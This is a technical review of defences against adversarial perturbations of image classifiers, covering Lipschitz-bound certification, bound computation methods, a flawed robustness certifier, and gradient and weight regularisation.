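# Lipschitz smoothness regularisation and learned denoising as defences against input perturbations

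## Small input changes and two places to stop them

A classifier is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way generally lack this property. A change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and anyone with a copy of the network can find such a change with little computation. This matters in practice because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), neural networks are now used for perception in autonomous vehicles and in software that analyses medical images.

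One family of defences bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Another leaves the classifier unchanged and runs the input through a learned denoiser first.

### Scores, norms and budgets

A digital image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images 32 pixels square with three colour channels, so d = 3,072. A classifier F maps such a list x to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

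An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector δ, from a set of allowed changes, such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses this definition and allows every δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

Most papers measure perturbations with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every number in the image at once, each by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them. RobustBench uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Researchers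 chose these values so that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues concede that robustness to such changes is necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could also shift an image sideways or alter its colours.

Figures for one norm do not carry over to the other, because each budget allows changes that the other forbids. If all d coordinates move by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 budget, however, allows a single coordinate to move by 0.5, half the range from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 RobustBench models, reports that on average 53.44% of CIFAR-10 test images withstood a standard attack at ℓ∞ 8/255, against 76.36%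 at ℓ2 0.5. Those averages come from different collections of models, and Bunzel regards the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat, so the higher ℓ2 figure should not be read as a sign of better defences.

### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. A defender wants to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a large network in general because, as Croce and colleagues point out, the problem is NP-hard for ℓp budgets even with a single-layer network. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on it.

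Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the attacks tried. A better attack might have caused more errors, so this figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested the same defended CIFAR-10 network against a one-step attack and against projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the classifier's loss and pulls it back inside the budget whenever it leaves. The network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

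To limit overestimates of robustness, RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning and includes one that works without gradients. Its leaderboard excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random steps, or an optimisation loop inside the forward pass, because these features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. This rules out denoising defences that rely on randomness.

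Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The label must be correct because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a confidently wrong prediction can also be provably stable. A proof method can fail on an input that is in fact stable, so CRA is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and often a loose one for networks not trained with certification in mind.

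For a given classifier and perturbation budget, certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the empirical accuracy. These bounds don't always show which of two classifiers is more robust. For example, a defence with 60% certified accuracy could be more or less robust than one with 70% empirical accuracy, because the first's true accuracy may be above 60% and the second's may be below 70%.

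### Why a network can shrug off noise and fail under attack

A linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score w·x. Adding δ to the input x changes the score by w·δ. Among all δ of ℓ2 length r, the largest change is r‖w‖, which occurs when δ points along w.

Now let δ have the same length r but a random direction. Its squared components along any d perpendicular axes add up to r², and since all directions are equally likely, each squared component averages r²/d. If we choose the direction of w as one of the axes, the component of δ along w is typically about r/√d, so the score changes by about r‖w‖/√d.

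To reach the decision boundary, random noise must be larger than an attacker's change by a factor of √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If an image lies 0.5 from the boundary, an attacker can reach it with a change of length 0.5, while random noise needs a length of about 28, which typically shifts each pixel value by half the full intensity range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the ℓ∞ version of this argument. The worst change with every entry at most ε in size is ε·sign(w), which moves each coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmd, where d is the number of pixels, so imperceptible changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness because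 designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

They supported this with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little compute. It replaces w with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and takes a single step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. As a control, they trained that network with random noise of the same maximum size. This hardly helped, as the error under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training the network on inputs produced by the attack cut the error to 17.9%.

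Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d factor still holds, up to constants, as long as the decision boundary is not too curved. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other noise distributions. Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between random noise and an unrestricted attack, in which the attacker may search only within a randomly chosen subspace of dimension m. The smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times the unrestricted one. They measured this ratio on four image networks, with subspaces as small as one hundredth of the input dimension, and the average came within 10% of the prediction every time. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the available dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times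 as large, which may still escape notice in a high-resolution photograph.

Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack.

### The Lipschitz constant

The factor ‖w‖ in the linear example has a general counterpart. A function F is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere. That is the global constant. The local constant near an input x comes from the same inequality with u and v restricted to a neighbourhood of x, and it can be far smaller. The function x² shows the difference: it has no finite global constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2.

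In their systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) relate the Lipschitz constant to gradients. For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain (one without gaps or dents), the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L equals the largest gradient norm in the domain. For w·x the gradient is w everywhere, so L = ‖w‖, and the worst-case shift in the output, r‖w‖, is L times the size r of the input change. With several outputs, the matrix of partial derivatives replaces the gradient, and its spectral norm (its largest singular value) replaces the gradient norm. Because a gradient gives the steepness only at the point where it is measured, sampling gradients can establish a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant but not an upper bound.

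The Lipschitz constant, like the perturbation budget, depends on the choice of norm. For ℓ∞ changes, the linear score has constant ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, which may be much larger than ‖w‖₂, the constant for ℓ₂ changes. The constant describes the scores, not the predicted labels. Labels jump at decision boundaries, so no classifier that predicts more than one label can be Lipschitz in its labels.

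The word "smooth" has two meanings in this field. In optimisation, a smooth function is usually one whose gradient is Lipschitz, so its slope changes slowly. In work on Lipschitz regularisation, a smooth function is one that is itself Lipschitz, so its slope is never steep. A linear score with enormous weights is smooth in the first sense because its slope is constant, but it is highly vulnerable to attack. The absolute value |x| is not smooth in the first sense because it has a kink at zero, yet it never changes faster than its input.

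### How the problem came to light

Brau and colleagues trace the systematic study of such attacks to Biggio and co-workers, who evaded support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem at test time. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label. To do this, they used a standard optimiser (L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The search succeeded on every sample they tried. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after changes too small to see.

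The MNIST experiments show that tailored perturbations can harm a trained network far more than random noise. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel raised one small network's error on training images from 0% to 100%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the error at 0%, and noise of 0.3 raised it only to 5%.

The perturbations also carried over between networks, so an attacker may not need access to the target network. Szegedy and colleagues split the training data in half and built perturbations against a network trained on the first half. Scaled up to a size of 0.1, these perturbations caused 98% error in a differently shaped network trained on the same half. They caused 43% error in a network trained on the other half, where noise of the same size caused under 3%.

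Szegedy and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the network's layers. A network is a chain of functions, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the functions' constants. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs, so the constant of a ReLU layer is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. For AlexNet's eight weight layers, they obtained bounds between 2.75 and 11, whose product is roughly 790,000 before counting the network's normalisation layers. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) describes this calculation as apparently the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant.

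That number is an upper bound, so it allows for adversarial examples without proving that any exist. The network reaches it only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can, and real perturbations may be stretched far less. Szegedy and colleagues made this point and added that small enough bounds rule attacks out. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training, the idea from which the Lipschitz approach developed.

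### Adversarial training, and two other places to act

Researchers compare most other defences with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min–max problem, in which the network's parameters θ are chosen to minimise the average, over the training data, of the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed δ, where y is the correct label. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimisation. On CIFAR-10, their network reached the 45.8% accuracy under attack reported above and 87.3% clean accuracy, down from 95.2% with ordinary training. The method has improved considerably since then, and the most robust of the 98 models that Bunzel lists at the same budget has 93.6% clean and 75.28% empirical robust accuracy. Adversarial training still gives no guarantee, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation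 in both training and testing.

Adversarial training specifies a goal, and the optimiser finds some function that meets it. A defender can also directly limit how a perturbation δ affects the output F(x + δ), by changing either the function F or its input x + δ.

One place to stop a perturbation δ is the function F itself. If F has a small, known Lipschitz constant L, its output moves by at most L‖δ‖ whichever direction the attacker picks, so a prediction with a large enough margin cannot flip. Bounding L also limits what F can learn.

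The second place to stop a perturbation is the input. The defender keeps the classifier F and puts a learned denoiser D in front of it, so that F receives D(x + δ), which the defender hopes is close to the original x. Researchers use the term purification for cleaning inputs with a learned generative or denoising model. F needs no retraining, and D can use what it has learned about natural images. But D is usually also a neural network with its own Lipschitz constant, and an attacker who knows about D can look for a δ that defeats both D and F.

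## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

Suppose a network gives a photograph the score 2.0 for "cat", 1.3 for "dog" and less for every other class. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close a gap of 0.7. If the defender knows how fast the scores can change as the input changes, they can calculate a distance within which no perturbation can close that gap. They don't need to run an attack or guess which attack to expect.

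### From a margin to a radius

Let the score vector F be L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, so that a perturbation δ moves it by at most L‖δ‖. Write a for the change in the winning score and b for the change in a rival's score. Both are entries of the change in F, so

a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The gap between the two scores shrinks by b − a. For any two numbers (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side minus the left is (a + b)². The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change while that is less than the margin. This gives the certified radius

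r = margin / (√2·L).

With L = 1, the photograph has a radius of 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. The margin is divided by √2 because, in the worst case, the winning score falls and the rival score rises by the same amount. Here each would move by 0.35 and they would meet at 1.65, a change of 0.35√2, or about 0.495, in the score vector. With L = 10, the radius for the same scores is only about 0.05.

A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin to 7, but it also multiplies L by ten, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues generalise the radius to perturbations measured in other ℓp norms by dividing the margin by 2^(1/q)·L, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In ℓ∞ the divisor is 2L, because each score can then change by the full L‖δ‖ regardless of how the others change.

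The certificate proves that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network calls a photograph of a dog a cat, it will still do so after any change shorter than 0.495.

### A local guarantee and a global one

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. Their theorem uses the slope of the class scores near the input instead of a constant for the whole network. Let c be the predicted class and j a rival, with scores F_c and F_j. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the gap F_c − F_j changes by at most ‖δ‖ times its steepest slope on that line. If S is the largest slope of the gap within distance R of x, then F_c stays above F_j as long as ‖δ‖ is less than both R and (F_c(x) − F_j(x))/S. The guaranteed radius is therefore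 the smaller of R and the lowest such ratio among all rivals.

The defender can choose R. Suppose the gap is 0.7 and the slope is at most 1 within distance 0.5 of x, but reaches 2 within distance 1. Then R = 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.5, while R = 1 certifies only 0.35. The theorem uses the largest certified radius over all R. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

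Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local slopes because they expected a good robust classifier to be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. A global constant reflects those transitions even for an input far from them. In their experiments the local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, so the radii were up to eight times larger. But they worked out the bound only for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. It could in principle be extended to more layers, but the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows quickly with depth.

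Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the coarser global constant to certify large networks. Earlier global calculations had given radii far smaller than the step between adjacent pixel values, even for small networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the √2 formula above, derived better constants for common layers, and trained the network to make its margins large relative to L.

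They also gave a variant for networks that end in a linear layer. If w_i is the row of weights that produces the score for class i, and the layers before the last have Lipschitz constant L_sub, then the gap between the scores for classes c and i changes by at most L_sub·‖w_c − w_i‖·‖δ‖. This bound is never looser than the one obtained by multiplying L_sub by the last layer's spectral norm and by √2, because ‖w_c − w_i‖ is at most √2 times that norm. It is much tighter when the two classes have similar weights, since their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

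Certificates based on a global Lipschitz constant need not be as loose as Hein and Andriushchenko feared. In a two-class problem, take as the score the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a global Lipschitz constant of 1 and makes the same decisions as any other score with that boundary. Its size at x is also the largest radius that any certificate could correctly give. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to have this property. A wide gap between local and global constants therefore results from how a particular network was trained, and a different score function can avoid it without moving the boundary.

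### Multiplying the layers

The formula needs a value of L that is at least the true Lipschitz constant, because a lower value can make the certificate false. A higher value keeps the certificate valid but gives a smaller radius than the true constant would.

The usual safe value is the product of the layers' constants, as in Szegedy and colleagues' calculation for AlexNet. The product is safe because, if f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

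‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L_g·L_f‖u − v‖,

and the same step works for any number of layers. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, their constants add, so a skip connection x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L_f. At test time, batch normalisation is a linear map, and Tsuzuku and colleagues merge it with the convolution before it and bound the two together. Standard attention layers are an exception: according to Brau and colleagues, they have no finite global constant, because they multiply functions of the input by one another.

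The product bound takes little compute because it needs only one spectral norm per linear layer, but it can be very loose. Take a layer with matrix diag(2, 0.1) followed by a layer with matrix diag(0.1, 2). Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But together the two layers multiply both coordinates by 0.2, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.2. Adding a ReLU between them changes neither the bound nor the true constant. For a margin of 0.7, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.12, while the true constant would certify 2.47.

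The bound is loose here because the direction that the first layer stretches most is the one that the second layer shrinks. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman studied this misalignment in an idealised network where each matrix has one dominant singular value and the singular vectors point in random directions. They found that each ReLU layer makes the true constant smaller than the product bound by a factor of about π. With five linear layers and four activations between them, the product would be too high by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. The overestimate is smaller in real networks because their singular values are closer together and training makes neighbouring layers depend on each other.

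Small errors in the activations' Lipschitz constants also multiply across layers. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but in a network with five sigmoid layers it makes the bound 4⁵ = 1,024 times larger.

For real image classifiers, the product of the per-layer Lipschitz bounds can be so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. AlexNet's product is roughly 790,000, so a margin of 0.7 gives a radius of about 0.0000006, far less than one step of pixel brightness (about 0.004).

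### Tighter bounds and their price

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. The difficulty comes from the number of possible on/off patterns of the ReLUs. For any fixed pattern the network is linear, and its constant is the spectral norm of a single matrix. The largest such norm over all patterns is an upper bound on L, though it may not be exact, since some patterns may not arise for any input. Pintore and Després (2024) point out in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron, so a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰.

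Virmaux and Scaman's method, SeqLip, treats each pair of neighbouring layers separately. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the width of a layer rather than the size of the whole network, but this is still too much for layers of ordinary width. They therefore search for the worst pattern by gradient ascent. In the cases small enough to check, the error was at most 1%. But if the search misses the worst pattern, it returns too low a value, so the result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

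Other methods stay on the safe side at a moderate cost. One of them, due to Combettes and Pesquet, rewrites the effect of a ReLU layer, a diagonal matrix D of zeros and ones, as ½(I + Z), where Z has entries of 1 and −1 and so never lengthens a vector. For two weight matrices this gives

‖W₁DW₀‖ ≤ ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖‖W₀‖.

In the diagonal example the right side is ½·0.2 + ½·4 = 2.1, about half the product bound. The number of terms doubles with every activation layer. Pintore and Després propose bounds for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms instead. The simpler bound replaces each weight with its absolute value, multiplies the matrices together and takes the norm of the result. This gives a valid upper bound because switching neurons off cannot increase a sum of absolute values. In the diagonal example it gives exactly 0.2. The bound is looser when positive and negative weights would have cancelled, because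 it adds their absolute values.

For the ℓ2 norm, the tightest general method is LipSDP, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced. It compares two inputs and follows the difference between them through the network. Let aᵢ be the difference between the two values entering neuron i, and bᵢ the difference between the two values leaving it. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, and hence bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for the smallest γ for which some non-negative weights λᵢ satisfy

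γ‖Δx‖² − ‖ΔF‖² ≥ Σ λᵢ·bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

for all values of Δx and bᵢ, where Δx and ΔF are the differences in input and output. The right side is never negative when the bᵢ come from real ReLUs. The left side is then never negative either, and √γ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

The diagonal example shows why LipSDP can give a tighter bound than the product. Put a ReLU between the two layers and take γ = 0.04, with weights of 0.02 for the first neuron and 8 for the second. The left side minus the right side is then (0.2Δx₁ − 0.1b₁)² + (0.2Δx₂ − 2b₂)², which cannot be negative. So √0.04 = 0.2 is a valid bound and also the true Lipschitz constant. The product bound uses only the largest stretch in each layer, whereas LipSDP tracks each coordinate through both layers.

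Such an inequality holds for all values exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising γ under that condition is a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. However, the matrix has a row for every input, neuron and output, so it becomes enormous for an image network. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds up the calculation, especially for deep networks, with no loss of accuracy. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes such methods as much less scalable than the product.

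LipSDP has to run only once per network, whereas local bounds need a new calculation for each input because they depend on which activation slopes occur near that input. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that exact local constants can be computed only for small networks and that the usual approximations certify nothing. Many defenders therefore keep the product of per-layer bounds, which takes little compute, and build layers for which it is tight.

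### The certifier is a program

The proof of the certified radius concerns real numbers, but in practice a program estimates L, computes the margin and compares them. If the program has an error, it can certify a prediction that an attacker can change. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three such errors in the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released with their method for training globally robust networks.

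The most damaging flaw was in the calculation of spectral norms. To estimate the spectral norm of a matrix M, Leino and colleagues used power iteration, which starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ then approximates the spectral norm. At each step, the code divided v by its length to rescale it to length 1, adding 10⁻⁹ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are very small, this constant can be larger than the length itself, so v shrinks at every step and the estimate of L comes out too low.

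To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no defence. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially the same. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, the certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images.

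The second fault affected inputs for which all classes have the same score. These lie on the decision boundary, so their radius is zero, but the certifier accepted them at any budget. When looking for the strongest rival, the code excluded every class that tied with the winner, so a complete tie left no rival. An attacker with access to the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The third fault was that the Lipschitz constant computed for a network with extremely small weights was rounded to zero, so the certifier accepted every prediction at any budget.

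Someone has to exploit these three faults deliberately, either by supplying the weights or by crafting the input. The faults matter to anyone who downloads a model and relies on the certifier to check its claimed robustness. On a network that Tobler and colleagues trained honestly, the faulty certifier certified 95.76% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3, while a certifier with a proof of correctness certified 95.74%.

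Even when implemented correctly, power iteration is unsuitable for certification because it approaches the spectral norm from below. The spectral norm is the largest possible value of ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, so the ratio for any particular v is at most the spectral norm. If a program stops early, its L is too low and its radius too large. An estimate 10% too low in each of eight layers would make the product 57% too low and the radius 2.3 times too large. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues derived a correction to add to the estimate. With one random starting vector, their theorem guarantees only about a 20% probability that the correction is large enough. Repeating the calculation from fifty starting vectors reduces the chance of failure for a layer to at most about one in 80,000.

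Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the spectral norm from above. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) developed it for convolutional networks in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. The method replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest grows relative to the others. After n steps, the method takes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and is never less than the spectral norm. The 2ⁿ-th root of that number is therefore an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

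For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives 1.58, then 1.955, then 1.997. Gram iteration gives 2.236 before the first step, then 2.031, then 2.001. Both converge quickly, but only the Gram values are safe to use in a certificate whenever the program stops, because they are never below the true norm.

Tobler and colleagues built their own certifier on Gram iteration and wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematical proofs about the code. The program computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It truncates matrix entries after 16 decimal places to keep the fractions manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error to the final answer. The proof relies on a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

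The exact arithmetic is slow, but most of the work happens only once per network. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify, whatever the size of the network. Other certifiers have reported median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds per prediction on comparable networks. The bounds were also tight enough to be useful. On MNIST, they certified the predictions for 95.74% of images, only 1.72 percentage points below the share whose predictions survived several attacks. The true share of robust predictions must lie between these two figures.

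The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which limits what it can certify on harder images. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified robust accuracy of 35.95% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141. Tobler and colleagues expect that adding biases would be straightforward and that convolutions may be possible. The proof also assumes that the classifier computes its scores in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating point and rounds at every layer. If the margin barely exceeds what the certificate requires, this rounding could change a certified prediction.

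## How smoothness is imposed on a network

Ordinary training puts no limit on how steeply a network's scores can change. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network classified it with a margin of 10.2, but moving the image only about 0.07 towards the decision boundary reduced that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does, had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the photograph. Methods for making a network smoother range from mild penalties on steep slopes during training, which give no guarantee, to strict constraints that rule steep slopes out.

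### Penalising the slope at the training points

The oldest method adds a term to the training loss that grows with the network's slope at each training example. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted small changes in the input to leave the output alone, so that a network would do better on unseen data. In its usual form, training minimises

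loss(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖²,

averaged over the training data, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update needs two passes of differentiation, hence the name. One pass finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the other finds how the size of that gradient depends on the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez later tested the penalty as a defence against attacks in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

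To first order, a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about ∇·δ, and the worst δ of ℓ2 length ε raises it by about ε‖∇‖₂. Penalising the gradient norm therefore resembles adversarial training with very small perturbations. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) credits Simon-Gabriel and co-workers with a proof that double backpropagation is equivalent to adversarial training with ℓ2 examples. Against ℓ∞ attacks the worst increase is about ε‖∇‖₁, so Finlay and Oberman penalised the squared ℓ1 norm for those attacks in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019). They also replaced the second differentiation pass with a finite difference, which estimates the slope from the loss at two nearby points, and found that this needed considerably less computation for large networks.

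Training on noisy inputs has a similar effect. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, added random noise ξ to each input, with mean zero and variance η² in every coordinate. For a network with one output y(x) and target t, expanding y(x + ξ) as a Taylor series and averaging over the noise gives

average of ½(y(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ ½(y(x) − t)² + ½η²‖∇y(x)‖² + a curvature term.

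The curvature term is proportional to the error y(x) − t. At the minimum, the network's output is close to the average target for that input, so the errors cancel on average and the curvature term drops out. That leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared slope. This result holds only when the noise is small, the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to fit the average target.

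Bishop's formula also suggests why noise is a weak defence. For an input with d dimensions, noise of total length r adds a penalty of ½r²‖∇y‖²/d to the squared error. Where the network fits its target, an attack of the same length adds about ½r²‖∇y‖², which is d times as much. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST control experiment, in which training with random noise hardly helped.

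None of these penalties gives a certificate, even at the training points, because the slope can change just beyond the point where it was penalised. For example, the score 1 − 1000·max(0, t − 0.01), whose sign gives the class, has zero gradient and therefore zero penalty at t = 0, yet the prediction flips just past t = 0.011. ReLU networks behave like this because they consist of linear pieces, and the slope of one piece does not limit the slope of the next. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) relays the same objection, that double backpropagation constrains the network only very near the training examples, but adds that there is evidence of a benefit when it is combined with adversarial training.

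A network can also shrink a penalty on the gradient of the loss by becoming more confident in the correct class, without moving its decision boundary further from the input. *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient norm of a two-class ReLU network equals (1 − p)ν, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class and ν is the local slope of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap is 0.7 and ν = 1. Then p is about 0.67 and the gradient norm is 0.33. Multiplying both scores by ten raises ν to 10 and p to 0.999, so the gradient norm falls to 0.009. If the network is linear as far as the boundary, the boundary is 0.7 away from the input in both cases.

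Penalising the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the scores themselves, closes this loophole because these slopes do not depend on the network's confidence. But the penalty still applies only at the training points, and a defender needs to know how the network behaves near a new input.

### Penalising the weights

A network uses the same weights for every input, so limiting the weights restricts its slope everywhere. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this in 2013. The simplest version adds the norms of the layers to the training loss. Another, singular value clipping, caps the singular values of each weight matrix at a chosen maximum.

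Parseval networks, which Cisse and co-workers introduced in 2017, push each weight matrix towards orthogonality. An orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. The penalty for a matrix W is

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β is the strength. It is zero exactly when WᵀW = I. Small norms alone would satisfy a plain norm penalty, but they would also make the signal fade from layer to layer. Orthogonality avoids this. It also avoids the misalignment that makes the product of layer bounds loose, because an orthogonal layer has no direction that it stretches more than the others.

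Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with step size and β both ½, is one step of Björck orthogonalisation, a standard procedure for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each singular value σ becomes σ(3 − σ²)/2, so repeated steps move a value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999.

In practice, each update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and only a few orthogonalisation steps are practical per update. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, with no guarantee of how close. A defender can still get a valid bound by measuring the spectral norms after training and multiplying them, but small excesses over 1 compound, so twenty layers with a norm of 1.05 each give a bound of 2.65.

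Weight penalties may not help against attacks even when they shrink the norms. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Liang and Huang trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, singular value clipping and a norm penalty of their own. AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to essentially zero at ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the networks at 1/255. ResNet-18 kept 37.0% accuracy without regularisation, 28.2% with the strongest weight decay and 20.0% with the strongest penalty on ℓ∞ norms. Milder settings sometimes helped, and one level of clipping raised accuracy to 43.2%. Liang and Huang also found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms as large as those of ordinary networks, or larger.

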